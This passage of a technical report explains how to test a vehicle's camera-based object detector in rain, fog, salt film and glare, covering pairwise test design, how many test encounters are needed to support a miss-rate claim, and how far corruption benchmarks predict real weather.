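| Held-out type | 12, including excavator, combine harvester, mobile crane and fallen scaffolding |
| Pose | Normal; on its side; towed backwards at an angle; arm or bucket raised, where possible |
| Heading | Front, side and diagonal |
| Visible fraction | 100, 50 and 25 per cent |
| Visible part | Upper, lower, left or right |

A panel directly in front of the object keeps the visible fraction nearly constant during the approach. In separate runs, the tester should place the panel several metres in front of the object so that the object comes into view gradually, which is part of the difficulty on real roads. Every arrangement needs a control run with a familiar car in the same place and, where possible, the same pose.

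The tester then records, at the van's stopping distance:

1. **Whether the detector reports anything there.** Any class counts, and so do several boxes that together cover the part of the object in the van's path. This avoids penalising a harmless split.
2. **Where the nearest edge is.** A box around the excavator's cab alone may leave its arm sticking out into the lane.
3. **Which class or damage score the object gets.** "Lorry" is wrong for an excavator but will make the van brake. "Bush" or "steam" may not.
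4. **Where the system expects it to go.** This matters most for towed vehicles and machines that turn on the spot.
5. **What the van does.**

Suppose the detector reports something in 48 of 60 approaches to held-out objects. It calls 42 of them vehicles or buildings and 6 of them bushes or steam, for which the van does not brake. The detector misses the object in 20 per cent of the approaches, but the van fails to brake in 30 per cent. A conventional score for the correct class would be zero, because the detector has no class for these objects.

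A detector could score well at detecting that something is there by reporting objects everywhere. The same test therefore also needs harmless scenes, such as empty roads, shadows, patched asphalt and steam from a manhole, and a count of how often the van brakes unnecessarily. The confidence threshold has to be the same as in the other runs.

Testing a detector on changed surroundings requires matched scenes, which differ only in the object being tested. At one junction, the tester might show the traffic light working, dark, turned away and missing, and write down the correct output for each before the run. The correct output for the dark light is "signal, off", a label that many label sets do not contain. When the light is missing, the detector should report no traffic light, and the van has to detect the conflict with its map. The tester can use the same method for signs that are clean,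 defaced or fallen, and for lane markings in several states of wear. The contrast between paint and road provides a measure of how worn the markings are.

The tester should also report the results by object type. With five approaches to each of twelve types, the 12 misses could be one per type. The detector could also have missed the crane and the fallen scaffolding on all five approaches and the harvester on two, in which case the van should not drive near a building site until the developer has fixed the problem. Repeating the approaches would narrow the uncertainty for these twelve types, but it would give no estimate of how many other types the detector has not yet encountered.

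## Choosing combinations and deciding how many tests are enough

A van that brakes for an excavator on a dry, overcast day may still miss one that is half hidden on a wet evening, with salt on the lens. To find out, the tester has to combine conditions. Suppose the tester of the delivery van chooses six factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Salt film on the cover, as share of light scattered | 0, 10, 25 and 50% |
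| Rain | 0, 5, 10 and 20 mm/h |
| Light | Overcast day; low sun; lit street at night; oncoming headlights at night |
| Visible fraction of the object | 100, 50 and 25% |
| Object | Pedestrian; pedestrian carrying a ladder; type held out of training |
| Distance | 20, 35 and 50 m |

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 cells, where a cell is a combination of one level from each factor. A single approach from 50 metres passes through all three distances, so 576 approaches would cover every cell once. At 15 minutes per approach, including set-up, that would take 18 eight-hour days and give only one result per cell.

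### Covering every pair of levels in 16 tests

Software testers have the same problem with program settings, and they often settle for a pairwise set, in which every pair of levels from two different factors appears in at least one test. The van's six factors have 183 such pairs: 48 among film, rain and light, 27 among the other three factors, and 108 between the two groups.

Each test contains 15 pairs, so 13 tests might seem enough. But film and rain alone form 16 pairs, and a test can contain only one of them, so a pairwise set needs at least 16 tests. By the same argument, a three-way set, which covers every combination of three levels, needs at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Sets of both sizes exist for the van. This one covers all 183 pairs:

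| Test | Film | Rain (mm/h) | Light | Visible | Object | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | Day | 100% | Pedestrian | 35 m |
| 2 | 0% | 5 | Low sun | 50% | Held out | 35 m |
| 3 | 0% | 10 | Lit night | 25% | Ladder | 50 m |
| 4 | 0% | 20 | Headlights | 25% | Pedestrian | 20 m |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | Low sun | 25% | Ladder | 20 m |
| 6 | 10% | 5 | Day | 25% | Held out | 50 m |
| 7 | 10% | 10 | Headlights | 50% | Pedestrian | 35 m |
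| 8 | 10% | 20 | Lit night | 100% | Held out | 20 m |
| 9 | 25% | 0 | Lit night | 25% | Held out | 35 m |
| 10 | 25% | 5 | Headlights | 100% | Ladder | 50 m |
| 11 | 25% | 10 | Day | 50% | Ladder | 20 m |
| 12 | 25% | 20 | Low sun | 50% | Pedestrian | 50 m |
| 13 | 50% | 0 | Headlights | 50% | Held out | 50 m |
| 14 | 50% | 5 | Lit night | 50% | Pedestrian | 20 m |
| 15 | 50% | 10 | Low sun | 100% | Held out | 20 m |
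| 16 | 50% | 20 | Day | 25% | Ladder | 35 m |

Testers usually build these tables with a program. It typically adds one test at a time, choosing the test that covers the most pairs still missing. This is quick but may produce a few more tests than the minimum.

Changing one factor at a time would also take 16 tests here. The tester starts with a clean cover, dry weather, daylight and a fully visible pedestrian at 20 metres, then makes each of the 15 possible single changes. These tests cover only 90 of the 183 pairs, and none of them combines two bad conditions, but they make it obvious which condition caused a miss. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013) call this the base-choice strategy in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. They cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults in which the strategy found as many faults as two combinatorial methods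 that needed more tests.

### Removing impossible combinations

Some pairs cannot occur. Suppose that rain of 20 mm/h washes off the thickest salt film before a run is over. Excluding that pair removes 108 of the 1,728 cells, but the pairwise set grows from 16 tests to 17 because test 16 is now impossible and its other pairs must still be covered. The tester replaces it with two tests, one with the thick film and less rain, and the other with the heavy rain and a clean cover.

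Testers can easily exclude too many combinations. Low sun and heavy rain can occur together at the edge of a shower, so that combination stays in the set even though it looks impossible. Conditions that often occur together can also occur separately, as when a lens is scratched but clean.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, apply the procedure to a larger example from Bosch, in which a child crosses at a junction. Ten factors, such as time of day, haze and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, gave 11,520 combinations. A rule that a wet or icy road always produces reflections reduced this to 9,216. The free program PICT covered all remaining pairs of factor values with 21 tests and all three-way combinations with 73.

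The Bosch team already had eight simulated scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs. PICT needed only 15 more tests to cover the rest. In a separate model of roads and lanes, the team added road friction after generating 420 tests. This required 63 new tests if all the old ones had normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random. Testers should therefore vary and record even factors that are not yet in the model.

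### What a coverage figure means

The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of feasible combinations of *t* levels that appear in it at least once. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, which counts a combination of factors only if all its combinations of levels appear. In their example, four tests of four yes-or-no factors cover 19 of the 24 pairs of levels (79 per cent), but only two of the six pairs of factors have all their pairs of levels covered (33 per cent). A supplier who reports "pairwise coverage" has to state which measure it means.

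Large test sets can have gaps too. According to SoS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, an article on a site for security researchers, 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left about 6 per cent of the two-way combinations untested. Gladisch and colleagues recorded which of 34 classes appeared in each image in Cityscapes, a public set of street images. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of the two-way combinations, such as one class present and another absent. The validation images covered 82.9 per cent and contained no tunnels.

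NIST and its partners offer tools for such counts. Kuhn and colleagues describe one that can also add the missing tests, and NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project with Virginia Tech, teaches testers to use another, designed for AI systems' data. No tool can check whether the factors and levels were well chosen. If the van's rain levels were 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm/h, the set would still reach 100 per cent coverage without testing heavy rain.

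### Failures that a pairwise set misses

In the table, only test 12 combines a 25 per cent film with low sun, and it does so in heavy rain. No test combines the two in dry weather, although the van may face this every week in winter. The 16 tests can cover at most 320 of the 847 three-way combinations, or 38 per cent.

The case for testing combinations of only a few factors rests on experience with software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90 per cent of software failures. According to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. But the evidence Kuhn presents for NIST in *Some problems in assured autonomy, and potential solutions* (2023) comes from 15 years of recalls of medical devices, whose software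 consists mostly of explicit rules. A trained detector has no explicit rule for "rain and low sun" that could be right or wrong, so the same limit may not hold.

NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in automated mode as a combination of four factors: a white lorry, a bright sky, the lorry's height and its angle. In the van example, the four factors have 4, 4, 4 and 3 levels, which give 192 combinations. A pairwise set of 16 tests has at most an 8 per cent chance of including any particular combination of all four, and a three-way set of 64 has at most a 33 per cent chance. Because such sets can miss these combinations, *Requirements-driven Test Generation* recommends adding random tests.

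The more serious difference is that a software fault usually appears whenever its trigger occurs, whereas a detector misses only some of the time. Suppose a thick film and low sun together cause a miss in 20 per cent of encounters, where an encounter is one independent approach to one object. A single test will probably show no miss, and the tester will mark the pair as passed. The tester needs 14 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. Running each of the 16 tests 14 times makes 224 encounters, which is still manageable. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) similarly defines coverage with a required number of data points for each combination, so a dangerous pair can require more than a harmless one.

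When a test ends in a miss, any of its 6 levels, 15 pairs or 20 three-way combinations may be the cause. After a miss in test 12, the tester repeats the run with a clean cover, then without rain, then in daylight, and so on, changing one factor back at a time. If removing either the film or the sun stops the misses, but removing the rain does not, the film and the sun are causing them together.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the results of the larger combinations instead of running them. If two effects are independent, their success rates multiply. A detector that succeeds in 90 per cent of cases behind a film and in 80 per cent under low sun should then succeed in 72 per cent with both. A measured rate of 40 per cent would show that film and sun make each other worse.

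The program runs every test with one or two image changes, at five strengths each, and trains a statistical model on the results. With three kinds of change, the model uses 91 tests to predict the other 125. One of the five trials used the detector YOLOv11 on 1,000 driving images, with changes in position, scale, contrast and brightness. Across all five trials, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured rate, but this count includes the tests used for training. In the most severe region, where none of the tests had been used for training, the largest average error was 10.9 points.

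Errors of that size are tolerable for deciding where to test next, but too large for showing that a miss rate is below 1 per cent. The direction of the errors is also unclear, because Arif and colleagues define error as predicted minus measured success but call positive values pessimistic. A prediction above the measured value is optimistic.

### A grid of 80.6 million situations

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose the grid that builds on the thirty camera noise factors. They use situation coverage, which asks how many of the listed situations a set of tests or requirements includes. They keep 22 factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels, give each two or three states, and combine the states within each group:

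| Group | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Variation between units | 72 |
| Change over time | 36 |
| Use | 108 |
| Surroundings | 12 |
| Neighbouring parts | 24 |

Each row of the grid then sets the conditions under which the detector must meet a requirement, such as finding pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.

The five lists add up to 252 rows, which a team could work through. Combining the lists in full would give 80,621,568 tests, which would take about 153 years at one test per minute. The proposal is manageable because it never combines the groups, but it therefore omits the combinations that matter most in glare. Scratches belong to "use" and an overloaded sensor to "surroundings", so no row contains a scratched lens under a low sun. A pairwise set across all 22 factors would include that combination and still be small.

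The states also need better definitions. A "high" level of lens scratch is defined as one that impairs object detection, so the tester would have to know the result before choosing the level. Defining the level by the measured share of light scattered avoids this. Shahbeigi and colleagues' position paper reports no detector tests and leaves choosing the most critical rows to future work.

### Screening first, then searching for the boundary

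Testers should choose the levels of each factor based on how the sensor responds. In *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*, an earlier paper from the Virginia Tech team, Stowe, Beale and colleagues first tabulate which conditions they expect to affect each sensor. They then run a small screening round with two to four levels per factor, and add levels where the response is nonlinear or where two factors interact.

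The screening round found effects that a table drawn up at a desk could easily omit. A target's sideways offset had little influence on a camera's distance error in dry weather, but it did in rain. Oncoming headlights at dusk changed the distance accuracy of one lidar. The maximum ranges, in metres, contained a larger surprise:

| Sensor | Data sheet | Dry | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that reports objects | 250 | 133.3 | 116.3 |
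| 32-beam lidar | 100 | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| Solid-state lidar | 600 | 145.0 | 113.7 |
| Short-range radar, 24 GHz | 95 | 98.0 | 24.8 |
| Short-range radar, 77 GHz | 64 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
| Long-range radar, 77 GHz, narrow beam | 250 | 203.2 | 203.2 |

The 24 GHz radar lost three-quarters of its range in rain, which a tester would have missed by assuming that radar copes with rain and skipping that combination. Stowe and colleagues suspect the radar's tracking software. They write that rain shortened the range of all nine sensors by at least 10 per cent, but their figures for the 77 GHz radars contradict this. As in their later tests, the lidar figures describe the sensor, not a detector.

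Once the screening shows a strong effect, the tester can search for the level at which the detector starts to fail. On a wet road the van needs a detection range of 31 metres. If the detector achieves this at 10 mm/h of rain but not at 20, the tester tries 15, then 12.5 if it fails at 15, then 13.75 if it passes at 12.5. Testing these three levels narrows the range containing the boundary to 1.25 mm/h, whereas a grid with the same spacing would need seven levels between 10 and 20.

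Halving the interval works only if performance declines steadily. Vehicle 3 in the Virginia Tech tests did better behind twelve coats of shellac than behind three or six, and confidence in the altered stop sign rose and fell during the approach. A few random checks on the "safe" side of the boundary guard against missing such reversals. Each level also needs repeated encounters, because one lucky detection would send the search the wrong way.

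When there are many factors to combine, a program can search for combinations that cause failures. It runs simulated tests, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, changes them slightly and runs them again. NIST summarises a 2018 study by Abdessalem and colleagues in which such a search, helped by a model that learned where failures cluster, found 78 per cent more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary search. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, which NIST also summarises, three-way combinatorial testing found every type of fault, while search-based and random testing did not always do so. Those experiments tested automated driving functions, so they don't settle which method suits a detector. The share of tests that fail during a search cannot serve as a miss rate, because the search favours tests that are likely to fail.

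### Dropping conditions that have the same effect

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association shortens its lists by grouping causes with the same physical mechanism. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) instead groups corruptions, which are computed image alterations, by an overlap score, using one Faster R-CNN detector. It starts with nine corruptions: fog, rain, drops on the windscreen and six patterns of faulty pixels. A low overlap threshold leaves three. Fog represents both fog and rain, one pattern of faulty pixels represents all six, and drops on the windscreen remain separate. A higher threshold keeps a fourth corruption, a faulty column of pixels.

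The full benchmark has 151,200 images for each kind of road (28 versions of 5,400 images), so the saving is considerable. But the groups depend on the scene. Drops and faulty columns had an overlap of 0.38 on motorways and zero in the city. As visibility in fog fell from 200 metres to 20, average precision dropped by 69 per cent in the city and 49 per cent on the motorway, most steeply below 50 metres.

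Dropping rain from the van's tests on this evidence would be risky. The simulated rain resembles fog because it mainly shortens visibility, but real rain also wets the road and causes spray. As with mud and water, the tester should first compare rain and fog on a small real sample and check that the detector misses the same objects under both, because it can have equal miss rates under two conditions and still miss different people.

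For the van's tester, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Every listed cell, and the cause of each miss | Almost everything else, because it uses up the time |
| Pairwise or three-way set | No untested pair or triple | Larger combinations; frequency |
| Random sample of real encounters | An honest average miss rate | Rare conditions |
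| Boundary search | The severity at which the detector fails | A miss rate; failures away from the search path |
| Dropping near-duplicates | Time for other tests | Differences that the comparison did not show |

Random sampling also covers pairs less efficiently. In the Bosch example, 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average, and 50 missed about three. For the van, 16 random tests would miss about 48 of the 183 pairs. This matters a good deal on a track, where each test takes a quarter of an hour, but hardly matters in simulation, where it is easy to run 100 random tests and cover nearly every pair.

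### From no misses to a miss rate

Coverage shows which conditions the tester has tried, but not how often the detector fails in them. For that, the tester needs enough encounters. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each encounter, independently of the others. The chance that it misses nobody in *n* encounters is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The tester wants to claim that *p* is below some limit *L*. If *p* were in fact equal to *L*, a run without misses would be misleading luck, and the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of such luck. So *n* has to satisfy:

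*(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − L)*

For a limit of 1 per cent, this is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 encounters without a miss. For 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 2,995. Dividing three by the limit gives approximately the same number.

A detector must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

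If the detector misses once in 299 encounters, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1.6 per cent. To support the original claim of a rate below 1 per cent, the test needs 473 encounters if one miss is allowed and 628 if two are. The tester has to choose the number of encounters beforehand. Someone who plans 299, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473 has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing a detector whose miss rate is exactly 1 per cent, rather than the stated 5 per cent. Fixing the fault does not justify deleting the miss, because the repaired detector is a different one and needs 299 new encounters.

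### Why frames do not count separately

Frames from a single approach do not count as separate encounters, because they all show the same person in the same coat, under the same sun and through the same dirt. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next. Four three-second approaches at 30 frames per second therefore do not meet the requirement of 299 encounters, even though they yield 360 frames.

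Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r* between results from the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. A group of *m* results then carries roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

*m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

With 90 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.1, so the four approaches count as four or five encounters. The simplest method is to score each approach once, for instance by whether the detector found the pedestrian before the van came within stopping distance of her and kept detecting her from then on.

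Results from approaches at the same site can also be correlated. Suppose the tester makes 30 approaches at each of ten sites, and the correlation within a site is 0.2. The 300 approaches then provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. Even if the detector misses nothing, the tester can claim only that the miss rate is below 6.6 per cent. Adding sites, dummies and days helps far more than repeating approaches on the same morning, and a claim based on one dummy applies only to that dummy.

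The tester cannot make a separate claim for each cell, because 299 encounters in each of 1,728 cells would total 516,672. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to measure a false negative rate (the miss rate) on data that cover all real situations. They want to limit the test data and still cover the critical inputs.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful in *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*. They derive requirements for individual sensors, combine field tests, proving grounds and simulation, and conclude that the effort could be feasible. Testing each sensor against its own requirement can greatly reduce the number of encounters needed. Showing directly that a system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians takes 29,956 encounters. If a camera and a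 radar each miss fewer than 1 in 100 and their misses are independent, about 300 encounters per sensor are enough to support the same figure, with slightly lower confidence. But mud and heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, so this method is least reliable in the conditions discussed here, and the tester has to count how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian.

### Rare conditions and the average

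A miss rate for ordinary driving is a weighted average. Each condition's miss rate counts in proportion to its exposure, meaning the share of encounters that happen in it:

*average miss rate = sum of (exposure × miss rate)*

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the van's encounters with pedestrians take place in low sun with salt on the windscreen, and that the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 per cent of those encounters. This adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1 percentage point to the average miss rate. If the detector misses 0.05 per cent of pedestrians the rest of the time, the average is 0.15 per cent, which is well below a limit of 1 per cent even though two-thirds of all missed pedestrians are in the rare condition.

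The rare condition's share of the harm may be larger still. Misses in good conditions often last a few frames, so perhaps one in twenty causes a collision. If the glare lasts for the whole approach, perhaps one in two misses causes a collision. The rare condition then accounts for about 95 per cent of the collisions.

A random sample would probably not expose this. On average, only one or two of 299 random encounters would fall in the rare condition, and there is a 22 per cent chance that none would. There is a 74 per cent chance that the sample contains no miss caused by that condition. The van's tester should therefore test the rare condition separately, with as many encounters as a common one, and apply the exposure weights afterwards. The weights have to come from the van's routes and timetable, because the tester chose the mix of conditions in the test set.

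Testing common and rare conditions equally also reveals problems that extra training data may not solve. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, 2025) found that skewed data could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding data did not necessarily remove the effect.

### Estimating what nobody has met yet

All these calculations cover only the conditions on the tester's list. Field drives can show roughly how much is missing from it. Suppose the van records 1,000 independent encounters on its routes. The team sorts them by kind of difficulty, such as a tarpaulin on the road or a mirror-like puddle, and finds that twelve kinds appear exactly once.

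Exactly twelve of the 1,000 encounters are of a kind not found among the other 999. Each of the twelve would have been new to the team if it had come last, so about 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent, of future encounters should bring a kind of difficulty that the team has not met. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

The number of kinds seen twice helps to estimate how many are missing. If twelve kinds have turned up exactly once and eight exactly twice, a common formula estimates that at least 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 kinds remain unseen. This is a minimum because a hundred very rare kinds could remain hidden without changing either count.

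The 1.2 per cent limits what the tester can claim from tests of listed conditions. If the detector missed half of the objects in unfamiliar situations, those misses would add 0.6 percentage points to the average miss rate. No number of runs in known cells could therefore justify claiming an average miss rate of 0.1 per cent. A random sample of 2,995 real encounters without a miss could support that claim, because it would contain unfamiliar situations in their natural proportion.

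The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. If "blue tarpaulin" and "green tarpaulin" are separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, so the team has to fix the sorting rules before the drives. Someone also has to check the recordings for difficulties independently of the detector, because objects it silently missed would otherwise not be counted. The estimate holds only while the van drives under similar conditions. A thousand encounters between May and September may produce hardly any new kinds by the end, but they include no road salt, so the team has to restart the count of first-time findings at the first frost.

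## Corrupted images, simulators and real recordings

A tester who needs 299 independent encounters with a salty lens and a low sun may wait years for them on public roads. Creating these conditions by computer is much quicker, either by altering recordings made in good weather or by building the whole scene in a simulator. Pettersen and Zhu ran four detectors on 57,400 altered images in 11 hours on a desktop computer. A test track allows only 44 approaches in that time, at 15 minutes each.

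| Source of test data | Cost | Control | Realism | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | Very low | Same scene at any strength | Only the pixels or points change; the road stays dry | Labels from the clear original |
| Simulator | High to build and check, then low | Every object, distance and fault | As good as its models of sensor and weather | Exact |
| Track or rain plant | High per run | Good, though the rain is uneven | Real sensors and water, but dummies for people | Surveyed positions |
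| Road recordings | High, with long waits | Almost none | Complete | Hand-drawn labels, weakest in bad weather |

Altered recordings keep the labels of the clear originals, so a pedestrian completely hidden by the added fog still counts as a miss. Simulators can also produce clear and degraded versions of the same scene. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone-detection software in simulation. Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. The mAP fell by only 8.1 points in snow and 6.2 in fog, so a reader who saw only that score would underestimate the extra misses. In recordings from real roads, results may also differ between rainy and clear weather because the streets or traffic were different.

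Real recordings of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions Foggy Driving, a well-known set of real foggy road scenes with just 101 images. One recent detector study used 490 foggy images from ACDC, a larger set recorded in fog, rain, snow and at night. Those images show 2,134 cars but only 238 people and 23 buses, so missing one more bus lowers the share of buses found by about 4 percentage points.

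Weather labels can also be misleading. In BDD100K, a large US driving dataset, many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so a detector that does well on them may never have been tested on heavy rain.

### How a corruption benchmark works

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted 15 corruptions, or computed image alterations, from an earlier test of image classifiers. They fall into four groups:

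- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, so the benchmark tests a detector on 75 altered copies of the same images. The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC):

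*mPC = sum of the 75 AP scores / 75*

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the AP on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector trained on Cityscapes street scenes. Its AP was 36.4 on clean images and averaged 12.2 on corrupted ones, an rPC of about 33 per cent. On PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler everyday photographs, the same design had an rPC of 60 per cent.

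Developers may not train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector performs on corruptions it was not trained on. They can use four others for tuning.

The average, mPC, is a poor guide for the delivery van. Only four of the 15 corruptions belong to the weather group, and none imitates rain, mud or a low sun. If a detector's score in the densest fog fell from 20 to zero, its mPC would fall by only 20/75, or about 0.27 points, because mPC averages 75 scores.

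The severity levels have no physical unit either. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that they are set by software parameters, which favours controlled variation over physical realism. A large change to the pixels does not always harm detection much. Fog alters every pixel but leaves most outlines intact, and it harms detection less than impulse noise, which alters few pixels.

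Fog is another case where a filter differs from a physical model. In real fog with a visibility of 300 metres, about 90 per cent of the light from an object 10 metres away arrives unscattered, but only 37 per cent of the light from one 100 metres away. A filter that ignores distance obscures both equally. Foggy Cityscapes, another altered version of the street scenes, adds fog according to the distance of each pixel. Its three fog levels have stated densities, which a tester can convert into visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

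Pettersen and Zhu later replaced the five levels with a finely graded scale, and other researchers now report results for the worst corruption as well as the average. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, requires each level of its computed rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs on selected measures of appearance. This keeps the computed weather within a plausible range, but *CrowdCC* warns that it does not show whether models would rank the same in real weather.

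*CrowdCC* also checked whether its corruptions duplicate one another. The models' responses to two corruptions correlated above 0.90 in only one of 253 pairs, and between 0.80 and 0.90 in seven more. This is evidence against dropping many corruptions, which the earlier Faster R-CNN study did when it cut nine to three based on a single detector.

### Why the best relative score can belong to the worst detector

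Scoring a detector by the share of its clear-weather performance that it keeps in rain can favour one that performs badly in both. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clear weather and 63 in rain, while detector B finds 50 and 45. B gets the higher score because it keeps 90 per cent of its clear-weather performance and A keeps only 70 per cent, but B misses 55 pedestrians in the rain and A misses 37.

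Michaelis and colleagues found the same effect on real recordings from BDD100K. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on "stylised" copies repainted in the style of random paintings, and on both together. The repainting destroys texture, which pushes the detector to rely on shape.

| Training images | Clear, AP | Rain, AP | Rain, relative | Snow, AP | Snow, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
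| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99.3% | 23.6 | 84.9% |
| Stylised | 20.9 | 21.0 | 100.5% | 18.7 | 89.5% |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 101.1% | 24.2 | 87.4% |

In snow, the detector trained only on stylised images has the best relative score but the lowest AP. In rain, it has a better relative score than the ordinary detector, but its AP is 6.6 points lower.

The relative score can also rise when the number of points lost stays the same. Five detectors with increasingly strong image-processing networks each lost between 17.6 and 18.1 points on altered images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their relative scores ranged from 50 to 65 per cent because the stronger detectors scored higher on the original images.

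Absolute scores also need to be measured at the right severity, because the ranking of detectors can change with it. In the thinnest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, the detector trained on ordinary images scored 30.2 and the one trained on stylised images scored 26.2. In the densest fog, they scored 18.7 and 22.5 respectively. The van's visibility limit of 200 metres lies between the two denser levels, so the scores at the two extremes don't show which of these detectors is better for it. The detector trained on both kinds of image beat them at every level, so it is the easy choice here.

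Relative scores are still in use. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Their Weather Robustness Index is the average score in bad conditions divided by the score in clear weather. DETR, a detector built on the transformer design also used in language models, had the lowest index, 0.69. The largest drop in any condition was 62.9 per cent, at night, and bus detection was affected most.

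These figures come from real weather, but the country and cameras also changed. BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, and the index has no clear-weather ACDC score for comparison, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar streets and buses. All four object classes count equally, so the 57 buses in the night images affect the score as much as the 2,000 cars.

DETR may have placed last partly because of how it was trained. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors at the same learning rate for 100 passes through the training images. DETR's developers used a tenth of that rate and up to 500 passes. Mahin and colleagues also used only one random seed, so their results do not show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

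### Where four detectors first fail

Pettersen and Zhu's first-failure measure does not use clean-image scores. The detector fails when it reports a different class or a box that no longer overlaps its original box enough. The table gives the averages for each effect. Of the 100 images, 60 came from dashcams and 40 from COCO.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
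| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Shadow | 51.2% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 10.4% |
| Sun flare | 84.4% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Brightening | 100.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 71.9% | 43.4% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN comes first in every row, so it leads however the seven effects are weighted, but the order of the other three depends on the weighting. Detectron2, for instance, is last overall but second in rain and sun flare. The name "Detectron2" is also ambiguous, because it refers to a software toolkit whose standard models include versions of Faster R-CNN. The 32-point gap between the two columns may therefore reflect training or settings more than the basic design.

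Pettersen and Zhu counted only the object that the detector recognised best in each image, which is the most serious limitation for a safety test. If the detector still finds a large car in the foreground but misses a pedestrian behind it, the image passes. The averages therefore probably overstate how much bad weather the detectors can handle when they have to find everyone in the scene.

The effects do not worsen smoothly either. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply between strengths of zero and 2.5 per cent, then partly recovered. In rain, it dropped suddenly at about 40 and 60 per cent. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the image-editing software because all the detectors reacted together. Rain at 40 per cent strength is therefore not twice as heavy as rain at 20 per cent, and testers cannot safely use the interval-halving search described earlier.

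### How well computed weather predicts real weather

If computed tests are only used to choose between detectors, the detector that does better on altered images needs to do better in real weather too, but its scores in the two don't have to match.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on altered Cityscapes images and on ACDC. The models perform segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so the results are indirect evidence for detectors. The comparison used the middle severity level. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly. The last column was calculated for this report, assuming normally distributed scores, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

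| Computed condition | Real condition | Correlation | Chance of ordering two models correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 74% |
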